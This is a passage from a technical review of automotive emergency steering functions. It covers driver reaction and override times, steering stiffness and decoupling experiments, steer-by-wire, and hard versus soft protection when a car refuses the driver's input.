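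Drivers who have looked away take longer. In *Automated Driving Systems* (2022), drivers busy with a visual task took 1.36 s on average to start avoiding an obstacle, and 1.09 s when the steering wheel guided them.

Drivers who are already watching the road still need time to work out what is happening before they can override. *Take-over performance in evasive manoeuvres* (Happee, Gold and colleagues, 2017) compared drivers in a simulator who met a blocked motorway lane at 120 km/h. Drivers who had been steering manually first braked or steered after 1.78 s on average. After automated driving, the average was 2.40 s for those who kept their eyes on the road while doing a memory task and 2.41 s for those who looked away at a screen. These drivers had seven seconds before impact and did not have to react as fast as they could, so 2.4 s is too long an estimate for a last-moment swerve. But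 the near-identical averages suggest that much of the extra delay comes from understanding the situation.

The driver in the running example has even more to work out, because the car gives no sign that it has missed something. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation in a simulator at 50 km/h. Without warning, the automation steered 24 drivers towards a motorcyclist it had supposedly failed to detect. In one version, the driver and the motor steered together throughout. In the other, the automation released control completely as soon as the driver applied 0.2 N·m, which is about 1 N at the rim of an ordinary steering wheel. Drivers reacted later in this second version, although it took almost no force to override.

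This suggests that override force may not be the main problem, but the evidence is only suggestive. George and colleagues detected the driver's response differently in the two versions, which may account for some of the gap. The drivers also knew that the automation could fail and experienced the failure repeatedly, so a driver on an ordinary trip would probably respond more slowly in either version.

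A driver whose hands are off the wheel can use up all the available time just taking hold of it. In *Driving Behavior during Takeover Request of Autonomous Vehicle*, Muto, Oikawa and colleagues (2022) measured how long 20 young men in a simulator took to grasp the wheel after a warning tone. They took an average of 0.94 s when facing forward with their hands on their thighs and both feet on the floor, and 1.51 s when sitting cross-legged and turned towards the passenger seat. Both times include hearing and reacting to the warning, but not turning the wheel.

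**Building torque.** Muscles take time to reach full force, which *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) represents as a lag between the steering a driver intends and the torque the arms produce. In a simple model of this kind, torque rises quickly and then levels off towards the intended value. With an assumed lag of 0.1 s, a driver who aims for 15 N·m takes 0.10 s to reach 9.5 N·m, the torque worked out earlier for 50 N at the rim. A stiff wheel delays weaker drivers more. A driver who can manage only 10 N·m takes 0.30 s to reach the same torque.

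Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed studies of takeover time, measured from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input. Study averages ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, with an overall mean of 2.72 s. The distributions usually have a long tail of slow drivers, so a design based on the mean gives many of them too little time. On-road times from four manufacturers were shorter, averaging between 0.83 and 3.10 s, and Liang and colleagues advise caution in applying simulator results to real cars. All these drivers were responding to a request, but a driver who has to notice an object the car has missed does not get one.

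### Why an override can have no effect within one second

In the simplest version of the example, the system starts to steer 0.89 s before the car reaches the stopped vehicle. A driver whose hands are on their thighs needs 0.94 s just to take hold of the wheel, even in the quickest posture that Muto and colleagues tested. This driver therefore cannot override the system in time, however little force that requires.

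A driver with both hands on the wheel does only slightly better. If the correction takes effect at 0.57 s, as quickly as the unassisted drivers steered around the box, 0.32 s remains, which is enough to shift the car by about half a metre, or less once steering lag is included. Only a driver who had already seen the object and was ready to steer could expect to move it much further.

Happee and colleagues cite thresholds from Winner that support this. Evasion is physically impossible below about 0.6 s to collision, and a driver cannot manage it in practice below 1 s. These thresholds depend on how far the car must move sideways. Moving 2 m in 0.6 s would take a lateral acceleration of 11 m/s², which is more than tyres can deliver on an ordinary dry road. But eight of the 13 unassisted drivers in the track test avoided the box with about one second to collision, because it blocked only about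 half of the car's path. The automation in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020) also switched on roughly one second before the obstacle, at a distance of 17 m.

Each second of earlier warning gives the driver one more second, but an Emergency Steering Function (ESF) does not have to give an earlier warning. Even an early warning is about the obstacle the system has detected, so it may draw the driver's eyes to the stopped vehicle and away from the object in the escape path.

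### Limiting the swerve compared with lowering the force

Designers can make the wheel easier to turn or make the swerve smaller. For a driver who aims for 15 N·m and whose correction takes effect at 0.6 s, cutting the override torque from 9.5 to 3 N·m saves about 0.08 s, assuming the same muscle lag. The sideways travel then falls from 1.8 m to about 1.4 m. Halving the lateral acceleration to 2.5 m/s² instead reduces the travel to 0.9 m, even if the correction still takes effect at 0.6 s.

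A cap on how far the car can move sideways works even if the driver never reacts. ESF can swerve at most 0.75 m towards a side with no lane marking. At a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s², the car starts to straighten from a swerve of that size after 0.39 s, before most drivers would have begun to resist it.

In ordinary lane keeping, the UNECE rules for driver control assistance systems (DCAS) allow lateral acceleration to build up at up to 5 m/s³. At that limit, the car has moved only 0.18 m sideways after 0.6 s, compared with 0.9 m in the example's swerve. An attentive DCAS driver therefore has a realistic chance of correcting the system.

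However, a smaller swerve avoids fewer crashes. If the car must move 2 m sideways to clear a vehicle, a 0.75 m sidestep is not enough. At half the lateral acceleration, the system has to start steering 28 m before the stopped vehicle instead of 20 m, and loses most of its advantage over braking. Capping the sidestep at 0.75 m also does not protect a cyclist riding within that distance of the car.

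A low override force still helps. The same cut in torque saves about 0.26 s for a driver who can manage only 10 N·m, and a driver who cannot reach the threshold cannot override at all. But once the force is down to what most drivers can apply, limiting the swerve will usually help more than reducing the force further.

### When speed, grip or hand position changes the answer

The next table uses the simple formulas and a 2 m sidestep. For packed snow, it uses an assumed maximum acceleration of 2.5 m/s² in any direction, consistent with the grip values in Lowe and Guvenç (2021), *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches*.

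| Conditions | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer | Sideways travel if the override takes effect after 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, dry | 0.87 s (12 m) | 0.89 s (12 m) | 1.8 m |
| 80 km/h, dry | 1.39 s (31 m) | 0.89 s (20 m) | 1.8 m |
| 130 km/h, dry | 2.26 s (82 m) | 0.89 s (32 m) | 1.8 m |
| 80 km/h, packed snow | 4.44 s (99 m) | 1.26 s (28 m) | 0.9 m |

Driving more slowly does not give the driver longer to correct a swerve, because neither the time to steer nor the sideways travel depends on speed. But it does remove the reason for swerving, because at 50 km/h the car can start braking as late as it could start steering and still avoid a collision. Braking also does not send the car towards something it has not detected.

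A wet road changes little for steering. Lowe and Guvenç give wet surfaces a friction coefficient of 0.7 to 0.8, which still allows a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². On packed snow the swerve has to start earlier, so the driver has 1.26 s instead of 0.89 s. But the driver's correction is also weaker, and if it takes effect at 0.9 s, it shifts the car only about 0.3 m before the car reaches the stopped vehicle. If the system overestimates the grip and waits until the stopped vehicle is 20 m away, the car moves only 1 m sideways before reaching it. Steering harder does not help because the tyres are already at their grip limit.

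Hand position matters most when the driver has about one to two seconds. At 80 km/h, the car travels 21 m before the average driver grasps the wheel from the quickest posture, and 34 m from the slowest. With less than a second available, the average driver is too late from either posture.

The answer also changes if the undetected object lies further along the escape path. Suppose the driver lets the S-shaped swerve finish, which takes 1.26 s, and then steers another 2 m sideways, which takes 0.89 s. To be avoided, the object has to be at least 48 m beyond the point where the swerve began. At that distance, an attentive driver with a delay of 0.9 s has time to spare, provided there is room to steer into. The override force and any suppression of the driver's input matter again in this case, because the driver has time to use the wheel.

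## Connecting the driver to the wheels during the manoeuvre

A driver can use the few tenths of a second available for an override only if the steering wheel still moves the road wheels. But that connection also lets a startled driver's grip affect the road wheels. In *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention* (Fricke, Schieben and colleagues, 2015), a simulated car steered by itself while 40 drivers faced a collision they could not avoid. At the first intervention, most of them held the wheel firmly or steered against it. In *Comparison of Steering Interventions in Time-critical Scenarios*, another simulator study, drivers damped the car's steering between 200 and 600 milliseconds, presumably after it began. Some of this resistance comes so early that it is probably bracing and has little to do with what the driver sees on the road.

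Designers have three main ways to handle the driver's steering during the manoeuvre. With decoupled steering, turning the steering wheel has no effect on the car's path. Stiff coupled steering leaves the driver connected to the wheels but resists strongly. Soft coupled steering resists weakly, so the driver can change the car's path with little effort, deliberately or by accident.

### How a driver yields or prevails

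In a coupled design, the motor usually acts like a spring that pulls the steering wheel towards the angle the system wants:

automation torque = K × (desired angle − actual angle)

K is the automation stiffness, measured in newton-metres per radian. Many papers call it impedance. The torque is zero when the wheel is at the desired angle and grows as the driver turns the wheel away from that angle.

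The driver's arms behave roughly like a second spring, which pulls the wheel towards the angle the driver wants. Gripping harder and tensing the muscles makes this spring stiffer, and relaxing makes it softer. If the arms have stiffness k, and the torque that centres the wheel on a real road is left out, the wheel settles at:

actual angle = (K × system's angle + k × driver's angle) / (K + k)

Suppose the system is turning the steering wheel towards 90 degrees left and the driver wants to go straight on. If the two stiffnesses are equal, the wheel settles at 45 degrees. If the driver relaxes, it moves further towards 90. To override the system, the driver has to tense further or aim well to the right of straight ahead.

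Engineers call this arrangement haptic shared control, because the driver and the automation both act on the wheel and the driver feels what the motor is doing. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compares it to two people moving furniture together. Its weakness in an emergency is that a frightened driver who freezes with both hands clamped on the wheel produces the same k, and the same driver's angle of zero, as one who is deliberately keeping the car straight.

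The stiffness values from a University of Michigan experiment, described below, show how much effort is involved. The following figures are arithmetic, not a result of the study. A driver holds the wheel straight ahead while the system wants 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians, and the rim radius is 0.19 m:

- Soft: 5.96 N·m/rad × 1.57 rad = 9.4 N·m, or about 49 N at the rim.
- Stiff: 18.46 N·m/rad × 1.57 rad = 29.0 N·m, or about 153 N at the rim.

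With the soft setting, the driver can hold the wheel almost exactly 90 degrees from the target before the force reaches the 50 N limit, compared with 30 degrees with the stiff setting.

With a spring law, the override force therefore depends on how far the driver wants to depart from the system's plan, so a designer who has to guarantee a maximum force must cap the torque as well as choose K. For example, the stiff setting with a cap of 4.8 N·m still resists the first 15 degrees as strongly as before, but never requires more than about 25 N. Lightly resting hands would hardly disturb such a system, and a determined driver could overcome it. The drawback is that a driver who has merely braced could overcome it too.

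The control law can also make resistance grow over time. Bhardwaj and colleagues added a term that increases for as long as the wheel stays away from the desired angle. With their settings for haptic shared control, a driver who holds the wheel at a constant distance from the target would feel the resistance double after half a second. An engineer who measures override force with a brief push would miss this increase. The same design replans its path every 0.3 s from the actual steering angle, which can move the target towards the driver's path and so reduce resistance, as lowering K would.

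### The Michigan experiment on emergency steering

*The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* compares the three designs in the same emergency. The researchers divided 48 drivers, aged 20 to 30, into groups of 16. The simulated car travelled at a constant 60 km/h, and neither the driver nor the automation could brake. Pedestrians, deer or vehicles came from the right and stopped in the middle of the lane, which left about one second to avoid them. The automation then steered left around the obstacle and brought the car back to its lane.

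The decoupled group felt the same motor torque as the soft group, but turning the wheel themselves had no effect while the automation was steering. The researchers told all drivers that the automation would always switch on and help, and it did so for eight obstacles per driver. In the last drive it failed. For half of each group, it did nothing when an obstacle appeared. For the other half, it steered into oncoming traffic although the lane ahead was clear.

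| Collisions when the automation... | Decoupled | Stiff coupled | Soft coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| worked as intended | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| failed to act | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| steered wrongly into oncoming traffic | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

When the automation worked, soft steering led to more collisions than stiff steering (p = 0.006) or decoupled steering (p < 0.001), and stiff steering led to more than decoupled steering (p = 0.033). When the automation steered wrongly, soft steering led to fewer collisions than decoupled steering (p = 0.007) or stiff steering (p = 0.035), and decoupled and stiff steering did not differ significantly. When the automation failed to act, the differences between groups were not significant (p = 0.147).

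The comparison between the soft and decoupled groups is the most informative, because drivers in both felt much the same torque and only the effect of their steering differed. Letting drivers' steering affect the car's path led to 29 collisions when the automation was right and prevented five out of eight when it was wrong. The design guaranteed the decoupled group's eight collisions out of eight, because those drivers could not change the car's path with the wheel.

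The stiff group's results are more worrying for designers who assume that a connected driver can always take over. These drivers reported recognising the false swerve but finding it hard to override in time. The connection made no difference to the outcome for seven out of eight of them.

The drives in which the automation did nothing need a different explanation. The motor was inactive, so its stiffness could not have hindered the driver. Two drivers in the decoupled group avoided the obstacle, so their steering must have been working. If the groups really differed here, the cause was what the drivers had learned to expect from the earlier drives. Drivers in the decoupled group said they had relied on the automation, and they reacted late or not at all.

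Groups of eight leave a lot of uncertainty. By a standard calculation, three collisions in eight are compatible with a true rate from 9% to 76%, and seven in eight with a rate from 47% to nearly 100%. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives p = 0.02 for the three groups together when the automation steered wrongly. For stiff against soft steering alone it gives p = 0.12, so that difference is less secure than it appears from the published value. The 128 obstacles per group are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they came from only 16 drivers. The published analysis appears to treat every obstacle as independent.

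With that warning, the counts can be used for a rough break-even calculation. Stiff steering led to 18 fewer collisions than soft steering per 100 correct interventions, but 50 more per 100 wrong ones. It therefore leads to fewer collisions overall unless more than about a quarter of interventions are wrong. A production system ought to be wrong far less often than that, which favours a stiff design. But the calculation treats a crash the car causes as no worse than one it fails to prevent, and few regulators or courts are likely to accept that.

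Both coupled groups also swung wider, about 4.1 m on average compared with 3.7 m for the decoupled group, and some drivers with stiff steering went over the edge of the road. The Michigan researchers suggest that these drivers first fought the motor and then gave in when they saw the obstacle. A stretched spring would then pull the wheel across quickly. In *Comparison of Steering Interventions*, stronger and longer torques also caused more overshoot, but the stronger ones did not prevent more collisions.

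None of the Michigan drives reproduces the running example, in which the system correctly swerves for the stopped vehicle but takes the wrong escape path. In that case the driver has to change the swerve without cancelling it. Soft steering seems best suited to this, because a modest push produces a modest change of path.

### Locking the driver out for half a second

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) looked for a design that would steer successfully against a braced driver but still let the driver stop a false swerve. Hesse, Schieben and colleagues summarise three experiments in *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*. In each, drivers met a sudden obstacle, and those with automatic steering also experienced a swerve for no reason. The researchers counted a false swerve as controlled if the car moved no more than 0.85 m sideways.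 No driver without automatic steering avoided the obstacle in any of the experiments.

| Design | Avoided the obstacle | Controlled the false swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled, up to 9.9 N·m (simulator, 100 km/h) | 12 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Coupled (test track, 50 km/h; false swerve at 30 km/h) | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Decoupled for at least 0.5 s (same test track and speeds) | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Decoupled until the driver countersteers by more than 22° (simulator, 100 km/h) | 37 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

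The first experiment used a torque equivalent to a force of about 52 N at a 0.19 m rim, close to the legal limit for an Emergency Steering Function (ESF). The car had to move 1.85 m sideways to clear the obstacle, but the torque was too weak to ensure this, and 18 of the 30 drivers hit the obstacle because they held on or steered back. When the system swerved without cause, the same torque was too strong, and 20 of the 30 left their lane. Hesse and colleagues concluded that, at least in these scenarios, no choice of torque alone would make the system both effective and controllable.

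A small tug on the wheel in the direction of the coming swerve seemed to help. Six of ten drivers who felt it controlled the false swerve, compared with one of ten who heard a beep and three of ten who had no warning. With groups this small, only the difference between the tug and the beep was significant. In the third experiment, no driver who felt a similar tug controlled the false swerve.

The track test used a Volkswagen Passat with steer-by-wire, in which signals replace the mechanical shaft. During the first half second, the car ignored the steering wheel. For the next 0.3 s, the driver could regain control by steering against the swerve, and after that the wheel reconnected regardless. *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* (Heesen, Dziennus and colleagues, 2014) describes the same 45-driver test and draws the same conclusion, that decoupling made the car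 better at avoiding the obstacle but the driver less able to counteract a false manoeuvre.

The coupled drivers' perfect score in the false swerve may only show that the motor hardly moves the car when someone is holding the wheel, which makes it easy to control but also of little use. In the real emergency, their car moved only 0.45 m sideways on average, compared with 0.36 m for drivers who had no automatic steering.

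The decoupled drivers countersteered by less than 22 degrees when the swerve was justified and by more than 22 degrees when it was false. They usually passed 22 degrees while their steering was still disconnected from the wheels, so the car made no use of this difference. Early resistance is therefore not all reflex, at least when the road ahead is plainly clear.

The third experiment applied this finding by reconnecting the driver at 22 degrees of countersteer instead of after a fixed time. In the false swerve, every driver regained control, but only after about 0.7 s on average, and by the end the car had strayed 1.7 to 2.0 m. Hesse and colleagues note that at 100 km/h the car would have strayed more than 0.85 m even if the driver had reacted after 0.5 s. This is consistent with the simple formula for sideways travel, which gives 1.25 m for a 5 m/s² swerve that the driver reverses after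 0.5 s.

Steering below such a threshold also has no effect, whereas in a coupled design even the first few degrees of resistance weaken the swerve. In the running example, the driver may need only a small change of path to miss the undetected object, and the steering needed for that might never reach 22 degrees. An ESF could not lawfully use the half-second lockout in any case, because its driver must be able to override it at any time.

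### When the system and the driver avoid different things

An experiment at Delft University of Technology is closer to the running example, because the system and the driver had to avoid different dangers. In *Road-Departure Prevention in an Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Situation*, Katzourakis, de Winter and colleagues (2014) asked 30 drivers in a simulator to swerve around an area marked off by pylons without leaving the road. The system's task was to keep the car on the road.

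One version of the system only added advisory torque to the steering wheel. This changed the measured torque but had no significant effect on the steering angle or the car's path, so it did not prevent road departures. The other version corrected the angle of the road wheels directly and overrode the driver's input. It kept cars on the road, but drivers then steered inadvertently and hit pylons.

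The result suggests that decoupling can do harm even when the system correctly identifies the danger it is reacting to. Every steering correction depends on the driver knowing how the car will respond to the wheel, and an unexpected response takes that knowledge away. The pylons in this experiment are much like an undetected obstacle, since the driver, not the system, had to avoid them.

Researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich have studied how effective a brief torque can be. In an experiment reported in Sieber's *Nutzergerechte Auslegung von Ausweichassistenz* (user-oriented design of evasion assistance, 2018), 60 people were each driving a real car at about 50 km/h when a dummy vehicle slid one metre into their lane. With about 1.2 s left, the car recommended a swerve by either jerking the steering wheel to the left with about 3.3 N·m for half a second or braking the wheels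 on one side to turn the car slightly.

Neither method had a significant effect on how far drivers turned the wheel or how far the car moved sideways. At this strength, the driver is clearly in charge but may not know it. Fewer than half of the drivers who received the jerk at their first encounter reported noticing a steering intervention, and nearly half of those who did notice mistook it for automatic evasion, although it was only a recommendation.

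One-sided braking also keeps the driver from working against a steering motor, because it turns the car without turning the steering wheel. But it rotated the car at only about 5 degrees per second. At 50 km/h, that corresponds to a sideways acceleration of roughly 1.2 m/s², about a quarter of that in the running example. *Automatic Emergency Steering with Distracted Drivers* (2015), another Munich study, tested three ways of automatically swerving a short distance sideways. It also found signs that the choice of actuator and the kind of feedback the driver gets both matter.

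If the driver cannot stop a false swerve, an oncoming driver may still be able to avoid the crash. Rüger, Nitsch and Färber tested this with 48 drivers in *Automatic evasion seen from the opposing traffic*. Each drove a real car at 50 km/h on an open test field while a head-mounted display showed an oncoming car swerving 0.75 or 1.25 m into their lane. When the gap to the furthest point of the swerve was two seconds, every driver avoided a collision. When it was one second, there were 22 collisions in 72 encounters.

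A designer could therefore reduce the harm from a false swerve by prohibiting the system from entering the opposite lane unless any oncoming car is at least two seconds away. This rule works only for oncoming cars that the sensors have detected, and it does not protect against hitting an object that cannot move out of the way.

### Sharing control before the emergency

So far the automation has started to steer only in the last second or two. A driver control assistance system (DCAS) steers all the time, so the driver meets its resistance well before any emergency. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared five ways of dividing this work, with 11 drivers in a simple simulator at 36 km/h. In two of them the driver or the automation steered alone. The other three were:

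- Automatic takeover: the driver steered until the automation predicted a collision and took control.
- Button takeover: the automation steered until the driver pressed a button on the wheel.
- Haptic shared control: both steered throughout.

Each run had ten obstacles on the centreline of the road. The researchers hid two of them from the driver and two from the automation.

| Collisions with obstacles that... | Automatic takeover | Button takeover | Haptic shared control |
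|---|---|---|---|
| both could detect | 3 of 198 | 5 of 198 | 1 of 198 |
| only the automation could detect | 19 of 66 | 4 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
| only the driver could detect | 0 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 2 of 66 |

Drivers and automation, when steering alone, hit every obstacle they could not detect and none of the others. Sharing control therefore prevented most of these collisions, but it caused a few with obstacles that both could detect.

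The shared schemes differed significantly only for obstacles the driver could not see. With automatic takeover, drivers were often unwilling to let go of the wheel, and they hit 19 of these 66 obstacles. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that steer-by-wire would change this result, because the car could swerve without turning the wheel in the driver's hands.

All three schemes worked well for obstacles that only the driver could see. The automation was either steering towards the obstacle or doing nothing about it, and drivers overcame the automation in all but three of 198 cases. However, they had about four seconds, compared with one second in the Michigan emergency study. They also knew that the automation would miss some obstacles, and it missed one in five.

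Even so, drivers who shared control reacted later when the automation missed an obstacle. Under haptic shared control, they left the centreline on average 9.7 m before an obstacle that only they could see, and 12.1 m before one that the automation could see too. At this speed the difference is about a quarter of a second. With button takeover, it was about a third of a second. The researchers think drivers were waiting for the automation to act, and note that drivers needed extra time to recognise the failure and press the button. A quarter of a second matters little when the driver has four seconds, but in the running example it is more than a quarter of the 0.89 s between starting the swerve and reaching the stopped vehicle.

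Haptic shared control had the fewest collisions overall, six in 330, compared with ten for button takeover and 22 for automatic takeover, mainly because it never did badly. The researchers suspected that they had made the motor too strong for cases in which the automation was wrong. The experiment had 11 drivers, ten of them men, so it cannot settle which scheme is safest, but it suggests that a driver who is already holding the wheel and feeling the motor has an advantage over one who must first take control.

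### Giving control back when the angles differ

When a decoupled manoeuvre ends, the angle of the steering wheel may no longer match that of the road wheels. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich lists this mismatch among the basic design questions and notes that it is worse if the driver has turned the steering wheel during the manoeuvre.

Suppose 15 degrees at the steering wheel normally turns the road wheels by one degree. The system has turned the road wheels 4 degrees to the left, which corresponds to 60 degrees at the steering wheel. The driver has turned the steering wheel 30 degrees to the right, so it is 90 degrees away from the position that matches the road wheels. If the car reconnects the steering wheel and road wheels at once, the road wheels swing 6 degrees to the right while the driver's hands stay still. At 80 km/h, that could make the car slide.

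One remedy is to blend the two angles:

road-wheel angle = (1 − w) × system's angle + w × driver's angle

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 over a set time. Blending avoids the jump but delays the driver's correction. In the running example, with a correction at 0.6 s, a 0.3 s blend increases the sideways travel from 1.8 m to about 2.8 m. A blend that makes the end of a successful swerve comfortable may therefore be too slow for a driver trying to correct a bad one, and a designer may need separate settings for the two.

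Another approach is to prevent the mismatch. In the Michigan study, the motor turned the decoupled driver's steering wheel towards the system's angle throughout the manoeuvre. If the driver's hands are relaxed, the wheel stays close to that angle. But a driver who resists holds the wheel away from it, so the mismatch is greatest for the drivers who most want control back.

The car could also leave the mismatch in place for a while and respond only to further movements of the steering wheel. A driver who turned it 15 degrees to the right would then immediately get one degree of correction to the right. But until the car had removed the offset, it would not go straight when the steering wheel was centred. The pylon collisions at Delft are a reason to be wary of this.

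The experiments are somewhat reassuring about the end of a correct swerve. Hesse and colleagues found that drivers handled it easily, and the Michigan researchers found no significant difference between the three groups in how long drivers took to resume control. But the Michigan researchers started timing only once the car was back in the centre of its lane, when the steering wheel and road wheels would have been nearly aligned, and they timed a button press rather than a steering correction. We can therefore infer little from their result about regaining control halfway through a swerve.

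### Changing the stiffness during the manoeuvre

Stiff steering is better when the system is right and soft steering when it is wrong, so the Michigan researchers suggest high stiffness when the system is confident and low stiffness when it is not. They would adjust the stiffness to the driver's intention, the precision of the sensors and the complexity of the surroundings. They did not test such a system.

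Varying the wheel's stiffness with the system's confidence cannot help in the case that matters most here, when an object is missing from the system's data, unless the measure of confidence also covers how well the sensors can detect objects in the escape path. In the running example, the system's confidence would be high, and it would stiffen the wheel just as the driver needed to move it. Varying the stiffness could help when a detection is doubtful, such as when a shadow resembles a pedestrian.

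The driver's behaviour is a more promising signal. Bhardwaj and colleagues mention designs that vary stiffness with how strongly the driver's muscles are engaged. A simple version would start stiff and soften if the driver kept pushing in one direction. Bracing tends to hold the wheel still, while a correction moves it, so the system could measure movement as well as torque. The 22-degree threshold at DLR worked on this principle, but its weakness was delay. A gradual reduction starting after a few degrees would let some of the correction through earlier, but also more of the disturbance from merely startled drivers.

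The system could also resist the driver more strongly in one direction than in the other. That raises the question of which inputs the system may refuse, which is separate from how hard the driver must push.

Whatever signal the designer chooses, any reduction in stiffness needs to be smooth. If resistance disappears while the driver is pushing at 50 N, the driver will turn the wheel further than intended. A torque cap avoids this problem because the resistance levels off instead of dropping.

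### What steer-by-wire makes possible in production cars

In a steer-by-wire car, one motor moves the road wheels and another produces the resistance the driver feels at the steering wheel. Software can therefore set that resistance independently of how much the driver's steering affects the road wheels, whereas a mechanical shaft ties the two together. The steering wheel could be easy to turn when the driver has full control, for example, or stiff even though turning it has no effect.

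For years this arrangement was found mainly in laboratories. Infiniti sold a steer-by-wire Q50 from 2013, but kept a shaft and a clutch that could restore the mechanical link after a fault. Tesla's Cybertruck, which reached customers in late 2023, has no such link. In 2025 NIO began delivering its steer-by-wire ET9 in China, Lexus announced the technology for its updated RZ, and Mercedes-Benz said it would sell cars with it from 2026.

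These cars have the basic hardware for the decoupled designs that DLR had to build into a research vehicle, but they do not necessarily lock the driver out in an emergency. Manufacturers promote steer-by-wire mainly for easier parking, quicker steering and less vibration at the wheel. The rules on overriding apply whether a shaft or a cable carries the driver's input.

A more useful possibility is to give the driver an easier override than a shaft would allow. The road-wheel motor can make the swerve while the steering wheel stays light. The driver's steering can then be added to the system's, so that turning the steering wheel 15 degrees to the right reduces the road wheels' angle in a leftward swerve by one degree. A driver who braced but held the steering wheel still would not disturb the swerve, while a deliberate turn would start to change it immediately. The disadvantage is that drivers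 would have to cope, in the middle of the manoeuvre, with the same temporary offset that complicates handing control back.

Settings from the older experiments will not transfer directly to such cars. Many steer-by-wire systems change the steering ratio with speed and turn the road wheels much further for a given movement of the hands. At a ratio of 15 to 1, DLR's 22-degree threshold corresponds to about 1.5 degrees at the road wheels. At 8 to 1 it corresponds to nearly 3 degrees, so the driver must make a far larger correction to reach the threshold. An engineer who adopts a threshold from a conventional car should convert it to an angle at the road wheels and test whether drivers can still reach it in time.

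## Deciding when the system may refuse the driver's steering

Even with a light wheel and a direct link to the tyres, a driver cannot steer if the software refuses the input. Designers must therefore decide whether the car should ever refuse a deliberate steering movement, and what evidence would justify doing so. Current UN rules require an Emergency Steering Function (ESF) and a driver control assistance system (DCAS) to yield to the driver's steering, but leave the makers of an automated lane keeping system (ALKS) a choice.

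### Hard and soft protection

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, distinguish two ways to stop a driver from making a dangerous move. Under hard protection, the car temporarily ignores the driver's input, and the driver cannot override it. Under soft protection, the steering wheel becomes stiffer than usual, but the driver can overcome the resistance by pushing harder.

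A car can provide hard protection by locking the steering wheel or, with decoupled steering, by cancelling the driver's steering at the road wheels. Coupled steering normally gives soft protection, but whether it is soft in practice depends on the driver. In the simulator experiments described below, overriding the strongest soft protection took 9.6 N·m, or about 50 N at the rim of a 38 cm wheel. A driver who can produce only 40 N in the time available cannot override it, so for that driver the protection is hard.

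Most research on refusing the driver's steering concerns lane changes, where the car resists if the driver starts to move into an occupied lane. In emergency steering, the car starts the manoeuvre and the driver resists it, but the designer faces the same conflict between the driver's judgement and the system's data.

### Three views on who should prevail

Under the principle of human-centred automation, associated with the aviation researcher Charles Billings, the driver can always override the system. The reasoning, as Inagaki (2011) explains in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, is that people bear the ultimate responsibility for safety and must therefore be in command. The guidelines of Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, which has brought together industry, universities and government since 1991, likewise require active assistance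 systems to let the driver override them.

The best argument for this view is that a driver can respond to things that no designer thought of and no sensor reported, whereas a refusal rule can only use the system's data. Japanese regulators also worried that drivers might stop paying attention if the car took every safety action for them.

**The system prevails in a short emergency.** The German Aerospace Center's half-second lockout put this view into practice, and UNECE's suppression clause permits it for an ALKS. Inagaki and Sheridan supply the theory. Drivers sometimes ignore warnings, and even those who respect them need time to interpret them. In their model, the chance of preventing a collision when the driver makes an unsafe move is:

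hard protection = P(system detects the move) × P(system judges it unsafe)

soft protection = the same product × P(driver gives way)

Suppose the system detects 98% of unsafe moves and judges 95% of those correctly. Hard protection then prevents 93% of the collisions. If 80% of drivers give way to a stiffer wheel, soft protection prevents 74%. Soft protection can never prevent more collisions than hard protection in this calculation, because its rate is the hard protection rate multiplied by the share of drivers who give way.

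The model classifies a lane change as safe or unsafe according to the traffic in the next lane, and has no term for a danger ahead. It therefore counts a swerve into an occupied lane as unsafe, even when the driver is escaping a worse collision, and counts refusing the swerve as preventing an accident.

**Authority depends on the situation.** Inagaki filled that gap in a Japanese essay, *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* (Can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?, 2018). In his example, a tanker lorry full of petrol brakes suddenly, and the driver behind is too close to stop and steers into the next lane without time to check it. Hard protection blocks the steering and keeps the car heading for the tanker. The baffled driver turns the wheel further and loses the remaining time.

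Inagaki's test is whether the machine can infer the driver's intent. A driver in a car park who stamps on the accelerator almost certainly meant to brake, so the car can safely refuse. A driver steering towards an occupied lane may have overlooked the other car, judged it far enough away, or accepted the risk of hitting it to avoid something worse. The machine cannot distinguish these cases, so Inagaki prefers soft protection for steering and accepts that some mistaken drivers will crash.

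Other researchers vary the driver's and the automation's authority continuously. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, review designs in which the car follows a weighted mix of the driver's and the automation's commands. The weight can be fixed or can change with the driver's state. This avoids a sudden switch of control, but designers still have to decide what should change the weight.

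### What simulator experiments found

A research group at the University of Tsukuba has tested these ideas since the 2000s. *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) compared an audible warning with an automatic safety action in a driving simulator. *Support by Warning or by Action*, a later comparison by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, found that both kinds of support prevented accidents. Drivers accepted automatic action as long as it could not surprise them.

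Itoh and Inagaki (2012), in *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change*, then tested a warning, soft protection and hard protection with a vehicle in the driver's blind spot. Hard protection prevented collisions more effectively than soft protection, and drivers found it as acceptable as the other two. In the earlier work, by contrast, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change, according to Inagaki and Sheridan. They suggest that people welcome help with something they have failed to do but are reluctant to let a machine stop them from doing what they want.

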